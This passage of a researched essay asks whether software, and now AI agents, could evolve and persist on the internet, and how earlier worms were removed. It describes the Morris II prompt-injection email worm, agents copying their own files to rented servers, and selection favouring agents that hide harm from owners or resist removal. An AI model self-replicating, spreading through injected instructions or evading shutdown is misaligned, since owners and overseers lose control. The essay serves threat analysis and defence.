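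Tierra runs on a virtual computer, a program that imitates a machine with its own instruction set, so the real computer handles everything in Tierra as data. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray gives safety as the most urgent reason for this design, since programs that evolved in real machine code might be hard to eradicate.

### Ray's reserve on the internet

Ray nevertheless wanted his organisms to have more space. *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (Ray, 1995) set out the plan for the networked version of Tierra. Volunteers would install Tierra on thousands of machines and donate spare processing time, and the organisms would move between the machines. Ray hoped for a digital counterpart to the Cambrian explosion, the rapid diversification of animal life more than 500 million years ago.

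According to the *Network Tierra FAQ*, the software that volunteers installed would neither copy itself nor evolve. The organisms could not read a volunteer's disk or reach non-participating machines. If an organism tried to move to an address outside the reserve, the system sent it to the closest matching address inside.

The first tests, in the winter of 1996–97, lasted a few days each and used about 140 machines in Japan, the United States and Europe. In *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms*, Ray and Hart (1999) describe what evolved from a seed organism with ten "cells", parts of a program that run at the same time. Two cells handled reproduction and eight gathered data. Some descendants evolved new kinds of tissue, sometimes when a piece of code was duplicated and the copies took on different functions.

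These results are interesting but fall far short of a Cambrian explosion, and the reserve seems never to have reached its planned size. The project also provides little evidence about evolution on the open internet, because every machine in it was set up to run the organisms and nobody was trying to remove them.

### Avida

Tierra did not show whether evolution could produce a complicated ability unrelated to copying. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested this in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) using Avida, a similar system in which researchers can reward programs for performing tasks. Each population began with 3,600 identical copies of a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but do nothing else. Programs that performed any of nine logic functions received extra processing time, so they reproduced faster.

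The hardest function, EQU, compares two strings of bits and marks the positions where they match. Only one of Avida's 26 instructions carries out a logic operation, and a program has to use it at least five times, in the right arrangement, to perform EQU. As a reward, performing EQU increased a program's processing speed 32-fold, while performing one of the simplest functions doubled it.

The complex function EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler functions were also rewarded. When Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50, even though more variants arose in these populations, about 21.5 million each compared with 12.2 million. EQU evolved by building on simpler functions that already helped the programs reproduce. No single simpler function was essential, and EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations after the researchers removed the rewards for one or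 two of them at a time.

In the population that Lenski and colleagues examined most closely, 111 mutational steps led to EQU, of which 45 were helpful, 48 neutral and 18 harmful. The last step before EQU appeared cut the program's fitness by more than half. But when the researchers reversed that mutation after EQU had appeared, the program could no longer perform EQU.

These results suggest a serious obstacle for malware that changes at random. A new method of breaking into a computer could evolve in small steps only if the unfinished versions also helped the program spread, and they usually don't.

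### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida each began with a self-copying program that a person had written. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, began with random bytes. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 strings of 64 bytes each, in a simple language where only ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. In each round they paired the strings at random, joined each pair end to end and ran the result as a single program, which could overwrite any part of itself. They then cut the pair apart and returned both halves to the soup. They did not score or reward the programs.

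Self-copying programs took over the soup in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. The researchers detected a takeover by compressing the soup, since a soup full of copies compresses much better than random bytes. Takeovers were about as common when they switched off random mutation, and the researchers concluded that the self-copiers arose mainly because programs rewrote themselves and one another.

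A follow-up by a team that included two of the same researchers casts doubt on that explanation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a test that can recognise a self-copier before it spreads. In ordinary runs of the soup, the first one appeared after about 5 million programs on average. Drawing completely random strings took about 29 million. But when the researchers drew strings in which about half the bytes were instructions, they needed only 450,000, and a small adjustment reduced this to 94,000. Interaction between programs was therefore not an especially good way to find self-copiers, although a self-copier needed it to take over the soup.

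Whether self-copiers arose depended heavily on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried a version of the language Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, and self-copiers took over in almost every run within 1,000 rounds. Self-copiers also arose on an emulated Z80, a real processor. None arose in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest self-copier the researchers could write in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long, or 25 bytes in a modified version of the language. Any particular sequence of 25 bytes turns up by chance about once in 10^60 tries.

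Cohen compared the spontaneous appearance of a virus to monkeys at keyboards. He was too pessimistic about some artificial languages but probably right about ordinary computers. Even Slammer, a small worm, had 376 bytes, which are unlikely to come together by chance, and ordinary computers don't pick random data and run it as a program. If self-propagating software evolves on the internet, it will almost certainly start from something that people wrote.

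### Why ordinary malware does not evolve by itself

Malware has changed greatly since the 1980s, but people wrote the new versions. Smith (2014) argues in *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession* that competition between types of malware and pressure from antivirus software determined which types succeeded, and compares this to one community of plants replacing another.

Left alone, malware hardly varies, because computers copy data almost perfectly. If one bit in 10^14 changed undetected during copying, about one in three billion copies of a 4,000-byte (32,000-bit) virus would contain an error.

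Ordinary machine code is also "brittle", as Ray calls it, because almost any random change stops it working. This is partly because its instructions often contain exact numbers, such as the address of the next piece of code to run. Ray designed Tierra's language with only 32 instructions and no such numbers. A Tierra program finds another piece of code by searching for a matching pattern, so it can still work after the code has moved.

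A programmer could easily make a worm that copied itself less accurately, but too many errors also prevent evolution. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the limit in the 1970s, for self-copying molecules. Suppose a program has L instructions and each is copied wrongly with probability u. The chance of a perfect copy is

(1 − u)^L ≈ e^(−uL).

Suppose also that the original reproduces s times as fast as its mutants. It can maintain its share of the population only if s × e^(−uL) is greater than 1, which means that

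u < ln s / L.

This limit is the *error threshold*. For a program of 1,000 instructions that reproduces twice as fast as its mutants, the threshold is ln 2 / 1,000, or about 0.0007 errors per instruction. Above that rate, faulty copies appear faster than selection can remove them, and the original disappears. Doubling the program's length halves the threshold.

The calculation so far assumes that every error does harm. If a share n of errors is neutral, meaning that the program works just as well afterwards, only the others count against it, and the limit becomes

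u < ln s / ((1 − n) L).

In the same example, the threshold rises to 0.0012 if 40% of errors are neutral and to 0.007 if 90% are. The original program may still disappear, but many slightly different programs that do the same job persist.

The share of changes that are neutral also determines how much variation selection can act on. At 0.0007 errors per instruction, half of the copies in the example contain at least one error. About one copy in 600 is both altered and working if only 0.5% of errors are harmless, compared with one in six if 40% are. A worm written in ordinary machine code would therefore lose almost half its offspring and produce very few usable variants.

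### What evolving malware would need

*Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011; written in 2008) examines what malware would need in order to evolve. It notes that all copies of a polymorphic virus behave alike, so a defence that recognises that behaviour stops every copy. Evolution would require a large population of copies that behaved differently. Ideally, 10% to 40% of changes would be neutral, but the machine code of ordinary PCs tolerates changes in only a fraction of a percent of its instructions.

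Their theoretical solution was to change larger units, with the malware occasionally adding a whole function from other software on the infected machine. Because the borrowed code already works, adding it would often do no harm and might very rarely help. Antivirus programs would act as the selection pressure by removing the copies they recognised. The design also weakens Spafford's argument that an evolving virus would have to be enormous, since the virus would not need to carry all the material for its own variation.

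Iliopoulos and colleagues supported the idea with past accidents. A damaged copy of the CIH virus could still spread, but most scanners no longer recognised it. A fault in Microsoft Word produced thousands of variants of viruses written in Word's built-in command language, and the damage often made no difference because Word skipped the faulty lines. These cases show that random changes can survive and even help a virus avoid detection, but not that they can give it a complex new ability.

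The paper's estimate of how quickly this could happen is optimistic. It cites an experiment in which bacteria took about 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to feed on a new substance, and claims that computer viruses could go through that many generations within weeks. A virus would need a new generation every 58 seconds to do so in three weeks. At 23 minutes per generation, the early doubling time of Code Red, it would take about 16 months. A worm would also run out of new machines long before reaching that many generations.

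Iliopoulos and colleagues concluded that complex adaptations would be "an expected result" if malware met all their conditions. They did not build such a program, and their conclusion leaves open whether anyone could. They also thought that evolution might make most such malware less harmful, as often happens with diseases.

### When a language model makes the changes

A language model can make large changes to a program without breaking it. Suppose a useful improvement requires changing 50 instructions at once. Even if each random change had a 40% chance of being harmless, all 50 would be harmless only about once in 10^20 tries. A model that can program might get a change of that size right in a few attempts. It might also avoid the obstacle that Lenski and colleagues found, because it can write a complicated function in one step without a reward for the simpler ones.

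Researchers began using models to mutate programs several years ago. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes an early system, Evolution through Large Models, that uses models trained on code as "intelligent mutation operators". The system mutates a program by prompting a model to edit it.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) applies the method to AI agents that write software. It is named after the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. The Darwin version replaces the proof with a test. It keeps an archive of agents, and in each round it selects some of them to modify their own code, such as the tools they use for editing files. It tests the new agents on programming tasks and adds those that work to the archive. The share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%, although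 the underlying language model stayed the same. Because the archive also keeps weaker agents, the search can pass through versions that score worse, as the Avida populations did.

Later systems changed how the search works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by its descendants. Another system, Hyperagents, can edit the procedure it uses to make modifications.

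*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used language models to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs share the memory of a virtual computer and each tries to make the others crash. In every round, the system evolved a new program to compete against all the earlier ones. The programs became better at surviving against a range of opponents, and separate runs produced programs that behaved similarly.

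In 1991 Ray listed Core War programs alongside viruses and worms as software that could copy itself but was unlikely to evolve. He put the effective size of Core War's instruction set at about 10^11, counting the numbers that its instructions contain, compared with 32 for Tierra's. Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that programs in a language too brittle for random mutation can still evolve when a model makes the changes.

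Edits made by a model also change what the error threshold means in practice. Suppose a worm rewrites itself each time it copies itself, only one rewrite in three works, and broken copies can't reproduce. The worm would persist if it made more than three copies on average before someone removed it. It could do better by testing each rewrite first and keeping the old version when the new one failed. Random mutation has no such check, so each harmful error wastes a copy.

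However, the experimenters decided what counted as success in these studies. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could not change how the system chose parents or maintained the archive, and Kumar and colleagues' programs had to win a particular game. None of these agents or programs had to find a computer to run on or avoid being deleted by a computer owner who didn't want it there. The studies provide good evidence that models can supply useful variation that later versions inherit, but almost no evidence about whether a program would last without someone selecting and running it.

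In the Core War study, the model was also separate from the evolving program, much as human authors were separate from the computer viruses they wrote. For software to evolve on its own, it would have to carry a model or keep access to one. The basic parts for this exist. The Toronto worm carried a model and sometimes rewrote its own code, and agents can leave notes that pass on what they learn to their successors.

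But such software would reproduce slowly. Ray's laptop ran about 12 million Tierra instructions an hour, enough for more than 14,000 copies of his original program. The longest chains of infection in the Toronto experiment reached only seven generations in a week. At that rate, a lineage could not try millions of bad changes, so it would depend on the model making good ones.

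## Would selection on the open internet produce persistent AI agents?

Selection already affects which AI agents become common, but so far people have done most of it, by deciding which agents to install, copy and keep paying for. Selection could produce agents that persist whether or not anyone wants them only if agents began to spread without those decisions. In early 2026 thousands of people gave AI agents long-term memory and connected them to a shared website, which gave researchers a first look at how close agents were to spreading on their own.

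### Hendrycks's argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that competition between companies and between countries may let natural selection, rather than designers' intentions, shape AI agents. Because he also holds that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, he concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish. By this he means that their behaviour spreads their own information, such as their code or habits, often at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass where a grazing animal will eat it, is selfish in the same sense.

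Hendrycks supports the first premise with Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Agents will vary, because companies and armies will adapt them to different jobs. New agents will resemble old ones, because developers copy, modify or imitate whatever worked. This doesn't require reproduction, since even a developer who trains a model from scratch reuses earlier designs and data. Some agents will spread more than others, because they are useful, merely appear useful or are hard to switch off. For example, a company is more likely to still be using an assistant in five years if its daily operations depend on it than if it could remove it in a minute.

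For the second premise, Hendrycks compares an agent whose owner tells it never to break the law with one whose owner tells it not to get caught. The second agent has all the options of the first and a few more, so it should do better on average. Altruism evolves in nature, for instance through kinship or the exchange of favours, but he doubts that either would protect people. He argues that agents have more in common with one another than with humans, and that they would benefit from exchanging favours with humans only while humans have something to offer.

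A population that meets Lewontin's conditions will change, but the conditions don't determine the direction. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, and thousands of years of selection have made them friendlier. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, responds to Hendrycks by arguing that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent people direct more of it, and that AI development resembles domestication. Foresight Institute's *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, which summarises a talk by Maarten Boudry, argues that this holds even in a highly competitive AI race, since people can keep selecting for helpfulness and against aggression.

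Hendrycks had anticipated the objection in an appendix, where he argues that people who choose under competitive pressure don't choose freely. When a company adopts whichever agent keeps it in business, the result is natural selection, whatever its managers would prefer. If one developer breeds selfishness out of its agents, another can sell a more competitive version that still has it. By the time people discover what is wrong with an agent, they may also depend on it too much to remove it, just as nobody can now shut down the internet and design a more secure one.

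The breeding comparison works best when the person who chooses the agent is also the one harmed if it misbehaves. An owner will get rid of an agent that cheats him, but may keep one that cheats other people on his behalf. Breeders also need to control reproduction, and rogue replication would remove that control.

In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry grants that Darwinian selection works in software as well as in living things and reliably produces selfish and aggressive creatures. According to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Reply to Boudry* (2026), he also agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat, but thinks they overstate how close it is. They invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. The principle gives a reason to prepare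 but doesn't establish how close the danger is.

### AI weeds

Hendrycks mostly has markets in mind, but "AI weeds", an essay by Joelle Jenny that the World Economic Forum published in 2018, describes selection on the internet itself. Jenny, who had negotiated on cyber security as a diplomat, starts with programs that tidy up and optimise computer systems. Their owners let them copy themselves, move around to reach data, rewrite parts of themselves to work better, and hide to avoid clashing with antivirus software. A program with all of these permissions can replicate with variations, and the versions that hold on to memory and bandwidth will accumulate.

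Jenny feared that this would slowly degrade the internet everyone shares, with networks clogging up and governments walling off their own parts, but she did not expect it to end the world.

The least convincing step is that the program hides from antivirus software. A legitimate program doesn't need to, because its maker can arrange for the antivirus software to accept it. Jenny also assumes that owners will inevitably grant every permission, but a company could easily refuse one. She was right, though, that people would grant these permissions for convenience. Eight years later, users were letting AI agents run commands, edit their own instructions and use their owners' accounts, mainly so that the agents could do more chores.

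### Spreading without the weights

An agent that has to copy its weights to each new machine spreads slowly and needs powerful hardware. If a model is already running there, the agent has much less to copy.

In 2024 researchers from Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and the software company Intuit demonstrated this with Morris II, a worm made of ordinary text and named after the 1988 Morris worm. It travels as instructions in an email. An AI email assistant that uses the email to help write a reply may follow the instructions and include them in the reply, which carries them to the next assistant. The worm could also extract personal data from the victim's email. Elgan reports in *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* that the researchers ran it only in a controlled environment, not on any public email assistant.

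*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports tests that used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. In one configuration, about one in five messages written by an infected assistant compromised a new assistant. At that rate, the reproduction number would exceed 1 if each infected assistant wrote to more than five uninfected ones before somebody cleaned it. A busy assistant could do that in a morning, but only if its correspondents used assistants that stored and reused incoming mail in a similar way. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a later, broadly similar attack that spread between more capable agents.

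Morris II has heredity but little variation, because it works by getting the model to repeat the worm's text. A model that paraphrased the text would introduce variation, but might also lose the instruction to copy it.

Those more capable agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to a computer and gives it a lasting memory. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, an agent's character and memory are stored as text files, and the agent starts every session by reading the file that describes its personality and values. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay published on the AI Alignment Forum in March 2026, points out that such an agent could reproduce by copying these files to another server and starting OpenClaw there.

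The files total about 50 kilobytes, which is about a dozen times the size of the largest viruses Spafford described but less than a two-millionth of the size of Qwen3.5-122B's weights. In the essay's harmless example, an owner tells her agent to copy itself. While she sleeps, it rents a server through her hosting account, installs OpenClaw and transfers its files. The same steps become worrying if the owner loses interest, or if the agent moves somewhere that no responsible person controls.

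Such a copy depends on others for a host, a model to call and, before long, money. It might start on free hosting, then earn money from small jobs, donations or fraud. If one AI company cut it off, it could send its files to another company's model, though it might behave differently there. The essay describes the likely damage as scams, spam and wasted computing power, closer to the harm from computer viruses than to an AI takeover.

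These agents would be unusually well suited to evolution. Unlike machine code, their files tolerate small changes, since a language model can still follow instructions that are missing a sentence or have an extra paragraph. Two agents' files can also be merged, much as sexual reproduction combines genes. And because a copy takes seconds to send, a new generation could begin far sooner than if each copy required transferring a hundred gigabytes.

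### Personas that people pass on

Some AI characters have spread with human help. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, by Adele Lopez, describes chatbot characters she calls Spiral Personas, which have a mystical interest in spirals and in their own awakening. She found them by going through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts. Users posted "seeds", prompts intended to call up a similar character in another person's chatbot, and "spores", records from which someone could restore a particular character. Some users moved their character to another company's model, often because the chatbot suggested it. Lopez tried a few seeds, and about half seemed to work.

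Her survey was informal, and she was looking for striking cases, so it can't show how common they are. The timing also suggests that a change in the model could have produced similar personas for many users at once, with the seeds adding more later. Cases jumped at the start of April 2025, just after OpenAI updated ChatGPT 4o on 27 March, and nearly all were among users of that model. If the personas had spread mainly from person to person, the number of cases should have climbed more gradually.

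*Persona Parasitology* argues that a pattern of information reproduces in these cases, and that the persona is more like a symptom of it. A character can therefore be sincerely kind while the pattern behind it harms its users as it spreads. Judging whether the pattern is dangerous would require looking at what happens to the people who pass it on, since the character's statements are little evidence of that.

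The pattern might also survive in training data. Lopez reports that many users post their characters' manifestos partly so that future models will learn from them. This could work in principle, as *The Moltbook Files* (2026) found that training a model on text written by agents lowered its scores for alignment and factual accuracy. But inheritance would be slow, with one generation per model, and the company training the model can filter the text.

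### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Most of its members ran on OpenClaw. Within days, agents there appeared to have founded a religion, invented a private language and written manifestos against humanity. Over 61 days the site reported almost 2.4 million posts and 14.3 million comments, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which identified about 175,000 agents that had written something.

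People were behind much of the activity on Moltbook. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have, an average of 88 each. A flaw also let people post directly under any agent's name. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners'. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly regular intervals, and an owner telling it to post will disrupt that pattern.

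Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough for Li to class them as autonomous. Another 54.8% posted irregularly enough to suggest human influence, and 29.9% fell in between. Li also traced six of the phenomena that had made headlines, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

These percentages are uncertain because an agent that posts on a regular schedule may still have been told what to post by its owner, and an agent might post irregularly because its server kept failing. Li checked the timing against promotional language and details of the owners' accounts, and found no significant relationship with either. The best evidence that irregular timing reflects human involvement comes from a 44-hour outage, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% had irregular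 timing, compared with 36.9% overall, as one would expect if attentive owners were driving those agents.

The more telling result for persistence is that three-quarters of the agents Li had classed as autonomous before the shutdown never reappeared in the period studied. Some owners may have become bored, but most of these agents still did not survive the loss of a login, which is a much easier test than a defender trying to remove them.

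Moltbook was also a poor place for ideas to evolve. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), which covers the site's first three and a half days, reports that conversations were shallow and that agents seldom replied to those who had replied to them. An early study that Li cites did find that about a third of messages duplicated popular templates. But four accounts, apparently run together, wrote 32% of all the comments in Li's data, so much of the repetition may have come from a few people with scripts.

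Li also measured how quickly the characteristics of a post faded as agents replied to one another. In threads that autonomous agents had started, the half-life was 0.72 replies. If the decline is exponential, the share left after three replies is

0.5^(3 / 0.72) ≈ 6%.

Selection can't build on a trait that disappears this fast. An agent's own files are much more durable, because it can copy them exactly.

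Forecasts of harm fell after the initial excitement. One commentator who had expected OpenClaw agents to spiral out of control within weeks or months conceded that they had not been autonomous enough, though they still seemed close. The essay on personality self-replicators put the chance of serious harm from them in 2026 below 20%, excluding scams started by people. One reason was that only a few companies then had models that could keep an agent going through long tasks, and those companies could cut it off. That reason has weakened as open-weight models have improved, and some have since copied themselves from machine to machine in tests.

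### Does selection favour harmless software?

Biologists who study parasites often assume a trade-off between harm and spread. A parasite that takes more from its host may produce more offspring, but it may also kill the host before the offspring can reach another. For software, removal is the equivalent of the host's death. The reproduction number, R, is again the rate of new infections divided by the rate of removal.

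Suppose a harmful variant of an agent spreads at a rate of 0.6 a day, and owners who notice the damage remove it at a rate of 0.5 a day, so its R is 1.2. A quieter variant spreads at 0.3 a day, but owners remove it at 0.1, so its R is 3.

If the two compete for the same machines, the quiet variant displaces the harmful one, even if nobody designed or preferred it. The quiet variant levels off when a third of the machines (1/R) are still free. The harmful variant can then cause only 0.6 × ⅓ = 0.2 new infections a day for each machine it holds, while it loses 0.5, so it dies out.

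This result depends on owners noticing the harm and removing the software because of it. The table shows what happens to the same two variants if owners behave differently.

| What owners do | R of the harmful variant | R of the quiet variant |
|---|---|---|
| Remove what bothers them (0.5 and 0.1 a day) | 1.2 | 3 |
| Hardly ever look (0.1 a day for both) | 6 | 3 |
| Wipe every machine often, infected or not (0.5 a day for both) | 1.2 | 0.6 |

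The second row describes a hijacked TV box that sends spam. The spam harms strangers and the box still plays films, so its owner has no reason to act. In the third row, frequent cleaning eliminates the quiet variant but not the harmful one, because only the harmful one spreads fast enough to replace the copies removed. The cleaning rate would have to exceed 0.6 a day to eliminate both.

Speed can also matter more than R at the start of an outbreak, while there are plenty of free machines. If each copy of a variant makes 2 new copies a day and lasts one day, on average, its R is only 2, but it grows about 1,100-fold in its first week, while the quiet variant grows fourfold. The quiet variant would eventually outcompete the fast one, but by then the fast one might have done its damage, as Slammer did within minutes.

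A quiet variant may still do harm. Selection of this kind works against harm that the owner notices, so an agent that secretly copied passwords could do as well as one that did nothing. An owner might also keep an agent running for a long time because it earned him ten dollars a week, without asking where the money came from. The trade-off therefore supports Boudry where owners can see the harm and suffer it themselves, and Hendrycks where the harm is hidden from them or falls on other people.

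*Persona Parasitology* applies the same reasoning to the ways a persona can spread. A persona that depends on a long private relationship needs its user to stay well enough to keep talking, so it should become milder. A persona that spreads through users' posts needs them to function only long enough to post, and dramatic behaviour may attract attention. Once a manifesto gets into training data, it no longer needs its user. Patterns that pass directly between AI systems would be under no pressure to spare people, though they wouldn't necessarily evolve to harm them.

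According to the essay, strong selection should produce distinct types of persona for different routes, some mild and long-lasting, others harmful and short-lived. If the personas still look much alike in late 2026, that would count against strong selection. The essay acknowledges that the populations may be too small and the generations too few for this test to be decisive.

### Do today's agents meet Lewontin's conditions?

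Today's agents clearly vary. *AgentWorm* reports more than 40,000 active copies of OpenClaw, whose owners can each write different files and choose different models. Agents also add to the variation by changing their own memory. In Bau Lab's *Agents of Chaos* (2026), three agents made 707 edits to text files over 22 days, and 71 of those edits changed their long-term memory, or about one per agent per day.

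Persistent AI agents partly meet the condition of heredity. A copy of an agent's files includes every edit made to them, along with any notes on what the agent has learned. Agents may also inherit from agents other than their parents. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) describes EvoMap, a service through which agents share and inherit strategies. But much of an agent's behaviour comes from its model, and when a company replaces that model, an agent with the same files may behave differently.

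The case for selection among agents is weakest on differences in reproduction. Some agents' files get copied more than others', but mainly because people choose to copy them. Hendrycks gives a stricter version of Lewontin's conditions, taken from Godfrey-Smith, in which the trait itself must be part of the reason for the extra copies. If a celebrity shares an agent that ends every message with a picture of a lobster, and a thousand fans install it because it is hers, the lobster becomes common without selection favouring it.

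Today's agents therefore meet the conditions for breeding. To evolve without breeders, they would also have to copy themselves on real networks, with a reproduction number above 1 for many generations. Agents have completed the separate steps in tests, but no test has shown a population sustaining itself this way.

To test whether selection had begun, investigators could collect the files of several hundred agents that had no active owner and work out which had descended from which. They would look for a change that was absent from the earliest copies and had become more common in several separate branches, such as a tendency to move to a new host before the free trial ended. They could then run copies with and without the change on a closed network. If the copies with it left more descendants, and nobody had been editing the files, selection would be the best explanation for its spread.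 A sudden rise in the number of agents would not be enough to show selection, because one person with a simple script can create thousands.

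## Could it be stopped once it had spread?

Nobody has had to remove an AI worm from the internet, but defenders have been removing ordinary worms and botnets for decades. They have often cut the software off from its operators but seldom cleaned every infected machine. Cutting off the operators would achieve much less against a worm that carried its own AI model and could choose its next step without orders.

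### Where defenders can intervene

A worm needs a weakness to exploit, a device to run on and a network to spread through. If it uses AI, it also needs a model, and the worm or its operator may need money.

| Where to intervene | What works against an ordinary worm | What changes if the worm carries its own model |
|---|---|---|
| The weakness | A patch closes the hole | The worm can try other known weaknesses, including some published after its release |
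| The device | Security software recognises the code and deletes it | The code may vary between copies, but gigabytes of weights and a busy processor are hard to hide |
| The network | Operators block the worm's traffic and the addresses that send it orders | It needs no orders, though its large file transfers may stand out |
| The model provider | An ordinary worm uses no model | No company can cut it off, as it could a worm that called its service |
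| The hosts of weights | An ordinary worm needs no weights | A public repository can delete the file, but infected machines can still pass it on |
| Its money | Police and banks can freeze the operator's income | A worm on hijacked hardware can do without income, but one that rents machines cannot |

A worm that carries its own model therefore avoids some of these controls, but defenders could still disconnect the machines that can run the model, such as those with GPUs in the Toronto test network. Deleting the model from public repositories would probably help less and would also take it away from legitimate users.

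### Conficker

The Conficker worm began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft released a patch. Each day, every infected machine checked a new list of 250 internet addresses for instructions. Defenders had to block every address on the list, because the worm's author could reach the machines by registering just one.

A security company had just tried this against the Srizbi spam botnet but could not afford to keep registering addresses, and the botnet's owners regained control after about two weeks. In early 2009 Microsoft, antivirus companies, researchers and the organisations that manage internet names formed the Conficker Working Group to share the work.

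Conficker's author soon made the task harder, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security. A new version of the worm generated 50,000 addresses a day, and the working group had less than three weeks to arrange blocks with more than 100 countries. Each infected machine tried only 500 of those addresses, so about 1% of infected machines would have contacted any single address the working group missed. But the new version could also pass updates directly between infected machines, which blocking addresses did not prevent.

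The group largely kept the botnet's author from using it. Small mistakes in March 2009 let the author update part of the botnet, and the following month some machines installed fake antivirus software. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that close to a million people paid $50 to $100 for the software.

Members of the group considered the clean-up their biggest failure. A year after Conficker appeared, it was still on 5 to 13 million computers. It disabled Windows updates and blocked security websites, and it used so little computing power that owners had no obvious reason to look for it. Some companies cleaned their networks and then reinfected them from USB drives.

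Asghari and colleagues followed the worm in 62 countries until September 2014. In a typical country, infections peaked in late 2010, almost two years after the group had begun to cut off the author. They then fell by about 0.9% a week, or 37% a year. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years, and at the same rate of decline it would take about another 15 years for that number to fall to a thousand. Infections seemed to fall even more slowly than people were replacing Windows XP computers, which suggests that deliberate cleaning achieved little.

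Germany, Japan and several other countries had set up centres to tell internet providers which customers had infected machines and to help those customers clean them. Asghari and colleagues found that these centres had no visible effect on Conficker. Providers may have ignored the worm because its author no longer controlled it. If so, they probably underrated the danger, because a machine with one old infection is often open to others. About 15% of the addresses in GameOver Zeus, a more recent criminal botnet, also appeared in the Conficker data. The overlap was 6% when the researchers compared the two day by day.

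### Mozi after its kill switch

Conficker's operators lost control of the worm, which stayed on its victims' machines for years. Mozi, a botnet that appeared in 2019 on home routers, video recorders and similar devices, has persisted even though most of its infections are short. Each infected device stores the program and sends it to new victims, so defenders have no central server to seize. In 2023 somebody, perhaps Mozi's creators or the Chinese authorities, sent out a kill switch that replaced the program with a harmless one, and many people thought Mozi was finished.

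*MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) counted an average of about 12,500 hosts infected with Mozi each day in 2025, compared with around 17,000 in an earlier study from 2022. The two studies may have counted differently, but the kill switch clearly did not eradicate the botnet. Mozi persisted without improvements, since the newest weakness it used dated from 2022 and no new version appeared during the study.

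The median infection lasted only about ten hours, yet the total stayed fairly stable, so each infection must have led to about one new one on average. Some of the new infections were probably in devices that had lost the infection and caught it again. The pool of vulnerable devices also grew in places. In September 2025 one internet provider in Pakistan went from four infected addresses to more than a thousand, and the researchers suspect somebody had connected a batch of old equipment.

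Mohammed and colleagues found a possible target for defenders. 83 devices, or 0.02% of the network, appeared in the contact lists of 71% of the others. Removing them might break up the network through which Mozi's devices communicate, although each device could still search for victims by itself.

### Worms that remove other worms

If a worm can reach vulnerable machines faster than technicians can, a second worm could in principle follow it and repair them. Somebody tried this in August 2003, after the Blaster worm had infected Windows computers around the world. Nineteen research universities in one survey spent an average of almost $300,000 each in five weeks recovering from Blaster and its variants.

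The new worm, Welchia, got in through the same weakness as Blaster. It deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer, according to OODA Loop. It sometimes failed to install the patch. On large networks, so many computers tried to download the patch at once that the traffic brought those networks down, as Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* explains.

The Welchia worm disrupted Air Canada and the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps, where it nearly stopped web services on 50,000 computers. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that the Navy had had Microsoft's patch for a month but was still testing it. A Navy official said that such caution usually "rewards you; sometimes it penalizes you". Route Fifty's *Navy fences in Welchia worm* (2003) reports that the Navy later said it had contained the worm and that only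 the unclassified part of the network had been affected.

Weaver (2003), who had helped model the spread of Code Red, wrote on a security mailing list that the Navy's experience should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. One bad example doesn't prove that every such worm would fail, and a more careful programmer could have limited how many machines downloaded the patch at once. But Welchia's author couldn't know how much load each network could handle and didn't have permission to test it.

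Police have since removed malware remotely with more control. In 2024 French police and the FBI removed PlugX, a worm that spread on USB drives and had a built-in command to delete itself, by sending that command from an address that infected machines still contacted. After getting permission from American courts, the FBI cleaned about 4,200 computers in the United States. The method works only if the malware still accepts remote commands, and police in each country need the legal power to use it.

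### RAND's drastic options

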